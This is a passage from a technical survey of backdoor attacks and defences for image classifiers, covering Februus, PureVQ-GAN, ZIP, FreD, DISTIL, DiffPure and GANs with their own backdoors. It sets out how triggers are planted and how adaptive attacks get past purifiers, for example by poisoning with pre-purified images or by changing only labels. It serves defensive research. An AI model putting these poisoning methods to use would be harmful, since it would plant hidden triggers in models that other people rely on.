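Februus added between 6.32 and 29.86 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, with the longest time for a face image of 224 by 224 pixels. Defense-GAN had needed more than half a second for a small greyscale digit. Februus runs its inpainting network once, with no search. Doan and colleagues compare the added delay with the roughly 100 milliseconds that self-driving systems can tolerate.

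### Attacks on the heatmap

Doan and colleagues also tested Februus against attacks designed to defeat it. Attacks that used several triggers at once, or one trigger in separate pieces, succeeded at most 0.32 percent of the time. A Post-it note covering a quarter of the sign succeeded 1.93 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 80.61 percent because the GAN had to fill in so much of the picture. The most effective attack was a *partial* backdoor, in which the trigger is meant to work only for certain people, here 50 out of 170. Februus reduced its success from 97.95 to 15.24 percent. In this attack the classifier has to recognise the face as well as the trigger, which may spread the heatmap over both.

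They then trained backdoored classifiers with an extra penalty on the heatmap for triggered images. A light penalty did not help the attacker, and a heavy one lowered both accuracy and attack success. The heavy penalty also reduced the classifier's average confidence to below 20 percent, which could alert a defender. This suggested that an attacker cannot hide a trigger from Grad-CAM without weakening it.

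Later attacks withstood Februus better. Some used dynamic triggers, which vary in pattern and position from image to image. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020), Februus reduced the success rate of three such attacks on CIFAR-10 from 100 percent to only between 72 and 82 percent. It reduced the success rate of a fixed trigger to 0.25 percent in the same tests, so the defence was working properly. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that Februus cut the success rate of ordinary backdoors to about 7 percent but missed the trigger when the attacker had trained the model to produce an innocent-looking heatmap.

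Another weakness of Februus is that it is quite sensitive to the threshold, as *Mask and Restore* (2023) found. A lower threshold removes more of the image, which helps on triggered images and hurts on clean ones. The best value varied from task to task, and a defender without clean test images has no good way to choose it.

Triggers that cover the whole image leave no separate region to cut out. *HaS-Nets* (2020) argues that the heatmap would mark too much of the image for a GAN to restore. In *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (2024), the heatmaps of triggered images instead highlighted the main subject, as they did for clean images, so Februus would cut out the subject and leave most of the trigger.

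### PureVQ-GAN: copying images through a codebook

Februus protects a classifier that already has a backdoor. Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, clean the training images so that the backdoor does not form. An encoder turns each CIFAR-10 image into an 8 by 8 grid, with a list of 256 numbers at each position. *Quantisation* then replaces each list $z_e$ with the nearest of 512 learned lists, called the codebook:

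$$e_q = \arg\min_{e_k} \|z_e(x) - e_k\|_2$$

A decoder draws the cleaned image from the 64 chosen entries.

Suppose each list had only two numbers and the codebook contained (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If part of a clean image is encoded as (0.9, 0.1), the nearest entry is (1, 0). If the poison shifts the code to (0.75, 0.2), the nearest entry is still (1, 0), so the decoder receives the same input as it would without the poison. But quantisation can also enlarge a small shift. If the code moves from (0.52, 0.1) to (0.48, 0.1), the nearest entry changes from (1, 0) to (0, 0), so a shift of 0.04 becomes a shift of 1.

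Branch and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot precisely control which codebook entries the encoder's output selects, but they did not test an adaptive attack. An attacker who knows the codebook could try to push the encoder's output across the boundaries between entries. The selected entry changes abruptly at these boundaries, much as a pixel value does when a defence rounds it, and Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) gets past defences that use rounding.

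PureVQ-GAN differs considerably from a frozen GAN. Its encoder, codebook and decoder learn together to copy images, with a discriminator that penalises unrealistic copies, and it does not search for a latent code. They learned from the same CIFAR-10 training set as the classifier, including its 1 percent of poisoned images. Branch and colleagues expect the clean 99 percent to determine what the model learns. That seems reasonable for faint poisons, but a bright sticker on 500 of 50,000 images might get its own codebook entry.

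Their tests used three attacks that alter images only faintly, typically by at most 8 or 16 of 255 brightness levels, and leave the labels correct. Narcissus implants a trigger, while Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope make the classifier mislabel a chosen image without one. Each cell gives the attack's success rate followed by accuracy on clean images, in percent. PureGen is an earlier purifier, shown here in its diffusion version.

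| Filter | Gradient Matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.00, 94.84 | 43.95, 94.89 | 46.00, 89.84 |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0.00, 92.80 | 1.64, 94.61 | 0.00, 91.43 |
| PureGen | 0.00, 90.93 | 1.64, 90.99 | 0.00, 91.53 |
| JPEG compression | 0.00, 90.00 | 1.78, 92.94 | 0.00, 90.40 |

Ordinary JPEG compression stopped the attacks about as well as PureVQ-GAN, though PureVQ-GAN's learned codebook kept clean accuracy one to three points higher. These poisons are evidently fragile, and the results are weak evidence about triggers such as a yellow Post-it note, which JPEG compression would leave clearly visible.

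The GAN component does not seem to remove the poison. Without the discriminator, the defence remained strong, but the copies were blurry and clean accuracy fell. A codebook of only 64 entries also brought attack success close to zero.

Branch and colleagues state that PureVQ-GAN is over 50 times faster than iterative purifiers because it needs one pass instead of hundreds of steps, but they give no running times. They also report a PSNR above 40 decibels for purified images, which corresponds to a typical error of less than three brightness levels. That accuracy is surprising because PureVQ-GAN encodes each image as 64 choices from 512 entries, which takes 576 bits, about a fortieth of the original's 24,576.

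### ZIP: blurring the trigger and restoring the picture

*Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents ZIP, a method for defenders who have neither training images nor access to the inside of the classifier. ZIP blurs the image to destroy the trigger, then restores the lost detail with a diffusion model pretrained on other images.

Let $A$ be the operation that averages each small block of pixels, and $A^\dagger$ the one that copies each average back to every pixel in its block. Any image then splits into a coarse part and a detailed part:

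$$x = A^\dagger A x + (I - A^\dagger A) x$$

For a block of two pixels with values 0.9 and 0.1, the coarse part is (0.5, 0.5) and the detail is (0.4, −0.4). ZIP takes the coarse part from the input and lets the diffusion model generate the detail. It enforces this throughout denoising, but more loosely towards the end so the model can also redraw some of the coarse part.

A trigger that adds (0.2, −0.2) to the block disappears in the average. One that adds (0.2, 0.2) survives the blur unchanged. Shi and colleagues derive this for the basic method, without the loosening. If $x_0$ is the ideal clean image and $p$ the trigger, the output is

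$$\hat x_0 = x_0 + A^\dagger A p + \delta, \qquad A\delta = 0$$

where $\delta$ is an error in the detail. The blurred trigger $A^\dagger A p$ remains. They expect it to be harmless because most triggers are faint and consist largely of fine detail, and because engineered patterns are unlikely to occur in the diffusion model's training pictures. This is the off-range hypothesis again, applied to a different kind of generator.

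They tested three attacks, two that add small patches and one, called Blended, that mixes noise into the whole image. Average attack success fell from 99.6 to 5.9 percent on CIFAR-10, from 100 to 7.1 percent on German traffic signs, and from 89.1 to 8.9 percent on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on clean images fell by 5.4, 0.9 and 3.0 points, respectively.

How well blurring works depends heavily on its strength. Against the Blended attack on Imagenette, averaging over two-pixel-wide blocks left attack success at 26.1 percent, while four-pixel blocks left it at 8.4 percent. Eight-pixel blocks left it at 7.7 percent but lowered clean accuracy to 71.0 percent, from 81.4 percent with four-pixel blocks.

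Shi and colleagues also compared ZIP with the method from *Mask and Restore*, which, much like Februus, looks for the trigger, masks it and fills the gap. On CIFAR-10, masking worked better against a patch trigger, with an attack success rate of 1.1 percent compared with 5.5 percent for ZIP. Against the Blended attack, the rate was 99.9 percent with masking and 7.8 percent with ZIP.

An attacker who knows how ZIP works can exploit it by poisoning the training data with triggered images that ZIP has already purified. The classifier then learns to respond to the traces of the trigger that ZIP leaves behind. When Shi and colleagues tested this, the original patch fooled the classifier 24.0 percent of the time without ZIP and 79.9 percent of the time when ZIP cleaned the image first. For the Blended attack, the rate rose from 21.8 to 75.2 percent. ZIP combined blurring with conversion to greyscale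 in these tests. Switching to blurring alone reduced the rates to 18.5 and 28.8 percent, but with greyscale alone the patch still succeeded 73.5 percent of the time. The defender therefore needs to keep the choice of transformation secret, though some choices do not help even when the attacker doesn't know them.

Independent tests of ZIP have produced conflicting results. In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) measured average attack success of 2.7 to 6.8 percent after ZIP across three datasets, slightly better than the original results. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) found that the Blended attack still succeeded 88.1 percent of the time after ZIP on ten ImageNet classes, whereas Yu and colleagues measured 4.6 percent on Imagenette. The two teams used different classifiers and poisoned different shares of the data, and a stronger trigger or a weaker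 blur could also explain the gap. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's results for a simple patch on CIFAR-10 fit the theory better. When they enlarged the patch from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 pixels, attack success after ZIP rose from 5.6 to 39.1 percent, as expected if a larger patch survives averaging.

### Natural-looking triggers that researchers have tested

The off-range hypothesis should be weakest for triggers that contain ordinary picture content. Yu and colleagues blended a faint cartoon into photographs and traffic signs. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested VSSC, an attack whose semantic trigger adds recognisable content instead of an abstract pattern. The table gives attack success in percent.

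| Trigger | No defence | After ZIP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon on Imagenette photographs | 84.4 | 15.8 | Yu and colleagues |
| Cartoon on traffic signs | 99.0 | 11.6 | Yu and colleagues |
| Cartoon on CIFAR-10 | 99.6 | 1.2 | Yu and colleagues |
| VSSC on ten ImageNet classes | 91.6 | 41.2 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |

VSSC is the best test of the four, since a transparent cartoon over a photograph is recognisable but hardly natural. VSSC also survived ZIP most often. However, the same team found that ZIP failed worse against some plain patches, so naturalness cannot be the only reason that triggers survive.

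Cutting the trigger out worked much better. TRIM, a defence by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, divides the image into regions and skips any larger than a quarter of the picture, to avoid repainting the subject. It fills in each remaining region in turn, checks whether the label changes, and then repaints all the regions that changed it. This needs no heatmap and makes no assumption about whether the trigger looks natural. TRIM left VSSC at 5.1 percent but did less well, at 16.3 percent, against triggers that vary with the image.

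More faithful restoration can also restore some of the trigger. SemPurify, the defence from Yu and colleagues, blurs the image as ZIP does but guides the restoration with two descriptions of the unblurred input: a list of tags, such as "church" and "tower", and a more detailed numerical summary. Against the cartoon trigger on Imagenette, using only the tags gave an attack success rate of 0.3 percent, but clean accuracy was only 56.8 percent. Adding the numerical summary raised clean accuracy to 79.4 percent and attack success to 6.1 percent.

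Diffusion purification has also failed against invisible triggers that don't resemble any natural object. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested its attack against DataElixir, which uses diffusion models to remove trigger features. On three datasets, DataElixir reduced attack success only from 98.3 to 78.3 percent, from 72.4 to 51.2 percent and from 97.6 to 81.5 percent.

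### Sunglasses, sunsets and features already in the data

None of the tests above used sunglasses, one of the most natural triggers, so we have to infer how a purifier would handle them. An accurate StyleGAN projection should keep the sunglasses on the wearer. SemPurify might even list "sunglasses" among the tags that guide the restoration. Februus has a better chance of removing them because they occupy one region, but it would have to repaint the eyes, which a face-recognition system needs.

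When a backdoor trigger is a change in the style of the whole image, there is no separate patch to cut out. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a CycleGAN, which translates pictures from one style to another, to make any image look like a photo taken at sunset. The pixel changes differ from image to image. At first, the poisoned classifier learned a shortcut and responded to any purplish picture, so they generated images with that shortcut, labelled them correctly and retrained, repeating this until the classifier relied on subtler features of the sunset style.

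The resulting models evaded three tools that scan classifiers for backdoors, but Cheng and colleagues did not report tests against image purifiers. A warm tint would largely survive ZIP's blur, and a generator trained on outdoor photographs can probably produce evening light. But the retraining made the backdoor depend on subtler features as well as the tint, and a purifier that redraws fine texture might disrupt those features even if the picture still looks like a sunset.

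The hardest case for the off-range hypothesis is an attack presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 by Xu, Yang and colleagues, in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*. The attacker changes no training images at all, only some of their labels. A conditional GAN chooses the trigger from features that the clean images already contain, such as a certain background colour:

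1. Train a generator with a switch $c$ that can be 0 or 1. A discriminator keeps both kinds of output realistic, and a recogniser network must be able to tell which setting produced an image. The generator also receives the class label, which discourages it from using features that define the class.
2. Score the real training images with the recogniser, and give those that most resemble $c = 1$ the attacker's label.
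3. At test time, pass any image through the generator with $c = 1$ to add the feature.

The recogniser makes the feature easy to learn, so the attack needs few false labels. With 0.5 percent of labels changed, it succeeded 97.9 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. It still succeeded every time after JPEG compression of the test images, which lowered clean accuracy to 77.6 percent. Its average success rate against nine advanced backdoor defences was 87.0 percent, although one defence reduced the rate to 23.9 percent.

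None of the nine was a generative purifier, so Xu and colleagues did not test projection, ZIP or PureVQ-GAN. These would probably fail, because the attack trains its triggered images to look like real ones, and a generator good enough to preserve clean images should be able to reproduce the trigger too. Compressing the training images with JPEG, which had worked almost as well as PureVQ-GAN against faint poisons, left this attack's success rate at 100 percent. Purifying the training set would help even less, because its images are already clean and only the labels are false.

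## Searching backdoored models through a clean GAN, 2019 to 2025

Purifying a test image leaves the backdoor in the classifier, and purifying the training set requires access to it. A company that downloads a trained classifier usually has neither the training images nor any idea what the trigger looks like. It may still be able to repair the classifier with a few suitable images of each class, which a GAN can help produce.

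The technique for this is *model inversion*, which searches for an image that a model assigns to a chosen class:

$$\min_x \; L(f_\theta(x), y)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $y$ is the class and $L$ is the usual loss. The classifier's parameters stay fixed and only the image changes. Model inversion began as a privacy attack that inferred people's genetic markers from a medical model. Later attackers tried to reconstruct the faces used to train a face-recognition model. A defender instead wants ordinary examples of each class for retraining. If the images for the attacker's target class contained the trigger, retraining on them would strengthen the backdoor.

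### Searching pixels and searching codes

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) searched over pixels and used the resulting images as a substitute training set. It then trained a generator to make patterns that push those images into each class. A class that needs an unusually small pattern is probably the attacker's target. To repair the classifier, DeepInspect added such patterns to some of the substitute images, kept the original labels and retrained on them. On German traffic signs (GTSRB), this reduced attack success from 98.9 to 8.8 percent, and accuracy rose from 96.1 to 97.1 percent. The generator learns which patterns fool one classifier, not what photographs look like, so it is not an image prior.

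Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) object in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* that the pixel search produces noise-like images with little recognisable content. They say these images are good enough for MNIST and GTSRB but usually fail on faces and CIFAR-10. In its own tests, however, DeepInspect repaired both backdoored face classifiers with little loss of accuracy, so noise-like images can sometimes work for faces.

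The alternative is to search a GAN's latent codes. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, introduced this as generative model inversion, or GMI. They trained a GAN on public images and then solved

$$\min_z \; -D(G(z)) - \lambda \log C(G(z))$$

The discriminator's score $D(G(z))$ is high for realistic images, and $C(G(z))$ is the probability that the classifier under attack gives to the chosen class. With $\lambda = 100$, the search ran for 1,500 steps from each of five random codes and kept the result with the highest class probability.

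GMI and the pixel search were both tested on three face-recognition models trained on 1,000 people, none of whom appeared in the GAN's training images. A separate face-recognition model checked whether each reconstruction showed the right person. The pixel search's reconstructions never did, even though the attacked models gave them the right labels. The pixel search had therefore produced adversarial examples. GMI's reconstructions showed the right person 28, 44 and 46 percent of the time. A GAN that generated realistic faces without using the attacked model scored zero, so the identities must have come from that model.

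Zhang and colleagues used the target model to help train GMI's GAN, rewarding the GAN for producing images that differed in the target's internal features. A defender who copied this step would let a backdoored classifier influence the supposedly clean GAN.

Later attacks refined the search. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (Chen, Kahla and colleagues) introduced a GAN designed specifically for inversion. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) aimed for images of each class that were varied as well as accurate.

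### Why realistic images are not enough

Chen, Zeng and colleagues turned GMI into a defence called FreD. It supplies images to I-BAU, an existing method that removes backdoors using a small set $B$ of labelled images:

$$\min_\theta \max_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \in B}\big[ L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta), \, y\big) \big]$$

The inner search looks for one pattern $\delta$ that makes the classifier mislabel as many of the images as possible. In a backdoored classifier, the trigger should be such a pattern. The outer step adjusts the classifier's parameters so that it labels the images correctly even with the pattern added, which should make it unlearn the backdoor.

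I-BAU normally uses clean images from the classifier's own training distribution. Chen and colleagues replaced these with GMI images and then with more realistic ones from a StyleGAN. The StyleGAN's traffic signs looked almost perfect, but the attack still succeeded more than ten times as often after unlearning with them as after unlearning with real images.

A pattern weaker than the trigger could change the classifier's predictions on synthesised images, so the inner search found that pattern and the classifier unlearned it instead of the trigger. The patterns found had an average size of 41.4 with real images, 35.7 with the StyleGAN's images and 32.2 with GMI's.

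Fine-tuning on synthesised images also undid some of the classifier's earlier learning, which lowered its accuracy. Once the classifier was trained, small parameter changes barely affected its loss on real training images. They had a larger effect on the loss for many synthesised images, so unlearning with those images moved the parameters further.

FreD adds a loss for each problem:

$$L_{dp}(z, \delta) = -\cos\big(f_\theta(G(z)), \, f_\theta(G(z) + \delta)\big)$$

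$$L_{mp}(z) = \big\| \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(G(z)), y) \big\|_1$$

The *data-perturbation loss* $L_{dp}$ is low if adding $\delta$ to the image does not change the direction of the classifier's outputs. The *model-perturbation loss* $L_{mp}$ is low if small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss on the image. FreD adds both to GMI's objective, with weights that the defender sets.

The images should withstand the most harmful pattern, but that pattern depends on the images. FreD therefore updates them in turn for each class:

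1. Draw a batch of random codes and set the shared pattern $\delta$ to zero.
2. Take a trial step that makes the images more stable under the current $\delta$.
3. Change $\delta$ to disturb the classifier's outputs on the trial images more.
4. Go back to the codes from before the trial step and update them using the full objective and the new $\delta$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 4,500 times.

The trial step lets the update to $\delta$ account for how the images will adapt, without synthesising a whole new batch for every candidate pattern. The published pseudocode needs care when $\delta$ is exactly zero, because the two outputs are then identical and the cosine is at its maximum, so its gradient with respect to $\delta$ is zero. Apart from rounding errors, $\delta$ would stay at zero, so an implementation should start it from a small random value.

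The losses worked best together. GMI images left a backdoored face classifier with 70.5 percent accuracy and 26.1 percent attack success. Adding either loss alone cut attack success to below 4 percent but raised accuracy by less than two points. With both, accuracy was 83.5 percent and attack success was 2.9 percent.

### How well FreD removes backdoors

For each task, Chen and colleagues trained the GAN on a different dataset from the classifier's:

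| Task | Backdoored classifier | GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | PubFig | CelebA |
| Traffic signs | GTSRB (German signs) | TSRD (Chinese signs) |
| Everyday objects | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |

The next table shows results for four backdoors on GTSRB. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images and then attack success, both in percent and averaged over three runs of I-BAU with 20 images per class. WaNet's trigger slightly warps the whole image, and Blend's mixes a pattern into it.

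| Trigger | Before repair | Real images | Pixel search | GMI | FreD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 98, 99 | 94, 5 | 17, 97 | 81, 16 | 94, 5 |
| Faint pattern with limited $L_2$ size | 97, 99.8 | 98, 6 | 95, 6 | 94, 48 | 94, 1 |
| Watermark | 98, 100 | 96, 1 | 62, 9 | 84, 30 | 87, 9 |
| Blend | 98, 100 | 96, 8 | 68, 55 | 82, 48 | 92, 22 |

FreD worked as well as real images against WaNet, but the Blend attack still succeeded on more than a fifth of triggered signs. Blend was also hard to remove on faces, where it succeeded 52 percent of the time after FreD and 44 percent even after unlearning with real images. The table also shows that using a GAN does not always help. Against the faint pattern and the watermark, GMI left the attack more successful than the pixel search did, although it preserved accuracy better against the watermark.

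A defender could skip the synthesis and give I-BAU the GAN's training photographs, labelled by the backdoored classifier. Against WaNet, this left the classifier with 26 percent accuracy and the attack with a 34 percent success rate. The photographs show Chinese signs, which do not cover all the German classes, so some classes had few labelled examples or none.

The GAN's training data doesn't have to closely resemble the classifier's. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a GAN trained on Tiny-ImageNet gave 89 percent accuracy and 2 percent attack success, about as good as one trained on CIFAR-10. A GAN trained on Caltech-256 gave 80 percent accuracy and 24 percent attack success. Caltech-256 is slightly closer to CIFAR-10 than Tiny-ImageNet is by the paper's measure of distance between datasets, but it has only about 30,000 images, which may be too few to train a good GAN.

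A small amount of real data helps when FreD uses it to guide synthesis. On PubFig, I-BAU with one real image per class reached 44 percent accuracy, and the attack still succeeded 35 percent of the time. Adding 20 FreD images per class, synthesised to match the real image's features, raised accuracy to 86 percent and reduced attack success to zero.

Chen and colleagues also used FreD images for adversarial training. Under PGD attacks with changes of up to 8 brightness levels, accuracy on GTSRB was 22.8 percent with FreD images and 16.2 percent with the same number of real ones. On CIFAR-10, real images did much better, at 42.3 percent compared with 23.6 percent for FreD images.

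### Looking for the trigger in the synthesised images

FreD uses a backdoored classifier to guide its search, so the search might reproduce the trigger in the images. To check, Chen and colleagues trained a detector on real and GAN-made images to distinguish clean traffic signs from triggered ones, and it made no errors on a held-out test set. They then synthesised 100 images per class from classifiers with several kinds of backdoor, and the detector found no triggers.

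The search might have missed triggered images that the GAN could produce, so Chen and colleagues added the trigger to each synthesised image and searched for a code that reproduced the result. The detector still found no triggers. This test is weaker than it looks because the search minimised the squared error over the whole image, and a faint or tiny trigger adds little to that error. The search could therefore reach a low error without reproducing the trigger.

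They also poisoned the GAN's own training images with a faint trigger. The detection rate was zero with 1 or 2 percent of the images poisoned, and 2 percent with half of them poisoned. Chen and colleagues connect this with the finding by Bau's team that GANs leave out objects that are complex or rare in their training data. But a trigger in half of the images is not rare, so the GAN probably had trouble reproducing faint detail.

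### The equilibrium theorem

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that a properly trained clean GAN cannot produce backdoored images. They model training as a game whose payoff is the Wasserstein objective used in Defense-GAN, the discriminator's average score for real images minus its average score for generated ones. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the scores of two images cannot differ by more than the distance between the images. At an equilibrium with value $V$, changing only the discriminator cannot raise the payoff above $V$, and changing only the generator cannot lower it below $V$.

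The simplest case contains the main idea. Suppose a share $q$ of the generator's images are backdoored and the rest match the real distribution exactly. Suppose also that every backdoored image is at a distance of at least 1 from every clean image. A discriminator could then score all clean images 1 and all backdoored images 0, for a payoff of

$$1 - (1 - q) = q$$

A generator could instead stop making backdoored images, which brings the payoff to zero against any discriminator. At equilibrium, then, $V \ge q$ and $V \le 0$, so $q = 0$. If the game only comes within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium, the same steps give $q \le 2\varepsilon$.

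This limits how often the generator makes backdoored images. To exclude them from its range, the proof needs two more assumptions: moving a code by some distance moves the image by at most $L$ times as much, and codes longer than some length $B$ produce only meaningless images. If one code produces a backdoored image, codes within $1/L$ of it cannot produce clean ones, because the images are too close to the backdoored one. The share $q$ is then at least the probability of drawing one of those codes:

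$$q \ge \left(\frac{1}{L\sqrt{2}}\right)^p \frac{e^{-B^2/2}}{\Gamma(p/2 + 1)}$$

where $p$ is the number of latent numbers and $\Gamma$ extends the factorial function. At an exact equilibrium $q$ is zero, which contradicts this positive lower bound, so no code can produce a backdoored image.

### What the theorem assumes

The bound is extremely small for a realistic GAN. DCGAN has 100 latent numbers, and a typical random code has a length of about 10. With $B = 10$ and $L = 1$, the bound is about $6 \times 10^{-102}$, so the theorem excludes backdoored images only if training comes within about $3 \times 10^{-102}$ of equilibrium. A larger $L$ makes this requirement stricter.

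Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that their GANs were far from equilibrium. A GAN that matched a half-poisoned training set would put the trigger in about half of its random images, but their detector found it in 2 percent of the synthesised images. Unless the search avoided triggers or the detector missed most of them, the GAN failed to match its training data. That failure helped the defence, but the theorem does not explain it.

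The proof in the paper's main text uses the generator's density on backdoored images, but a generator's range is too thin to have a density in pixel space. Kabkab and colleagues' proof has the same problem. The appendix largely avoids it by calculating the probability of codes instead. However, because the range is thin, the generator's clean images are also unlikely to match real ones. If the generator's clean images are at least 1 away from real images, the best discriminator already scores real images 1 and everything generated 0, so recognising triggers can't improve its scores. Chen and colleagues remark that the result is then vacuous. This may be the normal case, since the representation error of Bora and colleagues' digit generator was about 2.0.

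The assumption about distance holds for many visible triggers. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, measured how far four triggers moved an image in $L_2$ distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The averages were 47.5 for a coloured polygon, 25.1 for a square patch, 3.1 for a pattern of nine pixels and 1.04 for a single pixel. The theorem depends on the distance to the nearest clean image of any kind, which could be smaller than the distance to the original.

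Natural triggers violate the assumption. If a trigger is a pair of glasses and the clean training set includes people with glasses, some triggered images are also clean images. A GAN at equilibrium should produce glasses as often as they occur in the training data.

The theorem can be true even though Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits in a GAN's range. The theorem concerns an image's content, whereas an adversarial example is defined by a classifier's mistake. A classifier can still mislabel some of the realistic images that a GAN produces at equilibrium. GMI's search could in principle end at such an image, for example a 4 that the classifier labels as a 9. A clean GAN alone does not prevent this, but FreD's data-perturbation loss makes it less likely by favouring images whose labels stay the same under small changes.

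### When the defender wants to see the trigger

A GAN that cannot generate the trigger is useful for making clean images, but it hinders attempts to identify the trigger. Sun and Kolter rejected ordinary generative models for this second purpose because the models' training data does not include the backdoor. Their method, SmoothInv, instead changes the pixels of one clean photograph. It averages the backdoored classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the image and follows the gradient towards the target class, which tends to reveal the trigger instead of adversarial noise.

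SmoothInv can run with or without a diffusion model that removes the noise before classification. On four backdoored classifiers, the recovered patterns worked 72 to 94 percent of the time with the diffusion model and 88 to 99.5 percent without it. The diffusion model interfered more with a trigger made of random noise. It erased the noise pattern, so even the true trigger stopped working and there was nothing to recover. Without the diffusion model, SmoothInv found patterns that worked 65 percent of the time, or 91 percent with a larger size limit.

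Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether generated images help people identify a trigger. They planted 12 backdoors in an ImageNet classifier:

- Four responded to a patch, such as a smiley or a strawberry.
- Four responded to a style applied to the whole picture, such as wood grain or jaguar fur.
- Four responded to an ordinary object in the scene, such as a fork or a doughnut.

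Nine tools then produced images meant to reveal each trigger. The tools included the feature-level attacks that Casper's earlier team had made by altering a generator's activations. For each tool, 100 people tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

The two generator-based tools were among the best, as was SNAFUE, which uses generated features to find similar natural photographs. But none of the nine tools led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style triggers. TABOR, a pixel-based tool designed to recover backdoors, was among the worst. Another leading tool produced its images with a small network that was not trained on photographs, so a pretrained generator was not essential. Casper and colleagues recommend combining tools, since each relies on different assumptions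 about what a feature looks like. The combination scored highest in their survey, but not by a statistically significant margin.

### DISTIL: detecting a backdoor without an exact copy

A defender who only wants to know whether a classifier has a backdoor may not need the exact trigger. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, look for any pattern that exploits the same shortcut. They start a pretrained diffusion model from random noise and, at each denoising step, push the image in the direction

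$$\nabla_x \log \frac{f(y_{\text{tar}} \mid x)}{f(y_{\text{src}} \mid x)}$$

which makes the classifier favour a suspected target class over a source class. They also add random noise at every step to disrupt fragile adversarial patterns. If the classifier assigns the finished picture to the target class with at least 95 percent confidence, they add it to other images of the source class and measure how far the classifier's answers shift. A backdoored classifier should shift much more than a clean one. The synthesis needs no clean data, but this last test does.

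DISTIL distinguished backdoored classifiers from clean ones with an average accuracy of 88.5 percent on BackdoorBench and 81.4 percent on TrojAI, two standard collections of such models. On six rounds of TrojAI, it scored 9 to 24 percentage points higher than a version that searched pixels, even though the pixel version also had clean images. The added noise contributed only one to four points. A diffusion model trained on LSUN, a collection of scenes such as bedrooms and churches, did only slightly worse than the default one, which suggests that the diffusion model's training images need not resemble the trigger.

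K-Arm, an older method, was more accurate than DISTIL on three of the six TrojAI rounds. In one of them, K-Arm's accuracy was 91.3 percent and DISTIL's was 83.1 percent. On backdoored object detectors, DISTIL's accuracy was only 63.7 percent, though the best alternative's was 54.3 percent.

### A GAN with its own backdoor

All of these searches assume the generator is trustworthy. Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, trained GANs that produce normal images from ordinary codes but images of the attacker's choice when the last number in the code is set to −100. They used two discriminators, one to compare the generator's ordinary output with the usual training images and the other to compare its output for triggered codes with the attacker's images.

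One of these GANs generated CIFAR-10 pictures from ordinary codes and handwritten digits from triggered ones. Its quality score for ordinary images was only 1.6 percent worse than a clean GAN's. A defender who inspected random samples would almost certainly miss the backdoor, because a standard normal distribution practically never produces a value as extreme as −100.

Such a GAN would violate an assumption of FreD's theorem, that very long codes produce only meaningless images. An attacker who supplied both the classifier and the GAN could make the generator produce the classifier's trigger. Salem and colleagues did not test whether model inversion would reach the special codes. Keeping every latent number within its usual range would block the value −100, but an attacker might choose a less extreme one. Training one's own GAN on trusted images is safer, and FreD's results suggest that those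 images can come from a different dataset from the classifier's training data.

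## Layered GANs and diffusion models as image filters, 2022 to 2026

A GAN filter rebuilds the whole image from a latent code, so it loses anything the generator cannot produce. Diffusion models avoid this by working on the image itself, and from 2022 most new filters used them. A few researchers kept the GAN but replaced the image's fine details with random ones instead of trying to reproduce the image exactly.

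### DiffPure: adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Its training adds random noise to clean images in many small steps until nothing else is left, and teaches a network to reverse each step. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and reverses all the steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used only the last part of this process. Their filter, DiffPure, adds a moderate amount of noise to the incoming image $x_a$:

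$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha} \, x_a + \sqrt{1 - \alpha} \, \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen time $t^*$ rises from 0 to 1. A pretrained model then removes the noise step by step, adding a little fresh noise each time, and the classifier receives the result.

On CIFAR-10, they used $t^* = 0.1$ against perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels. With the usual noise schedule, the added noise changes a typical pixel value by about 41 levels. It hides the perturbation less well than these per-pixel figures suggest, because random noise is spread over all directions. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 8 moves the image by about 443 levels in $L_2$ distance, while the noise typically moves it by only about 41 in that direction. Much of the protection must therefore come from what the diffusion model has learned about clean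 images.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but the proof does not show that they come close enough at any useful noise level. They also proved that, with high probability,

$$\|\hat x - x\| \le \|\epsilon_a\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma} - 1} \, C_\delta + \gamma \, C_s$$

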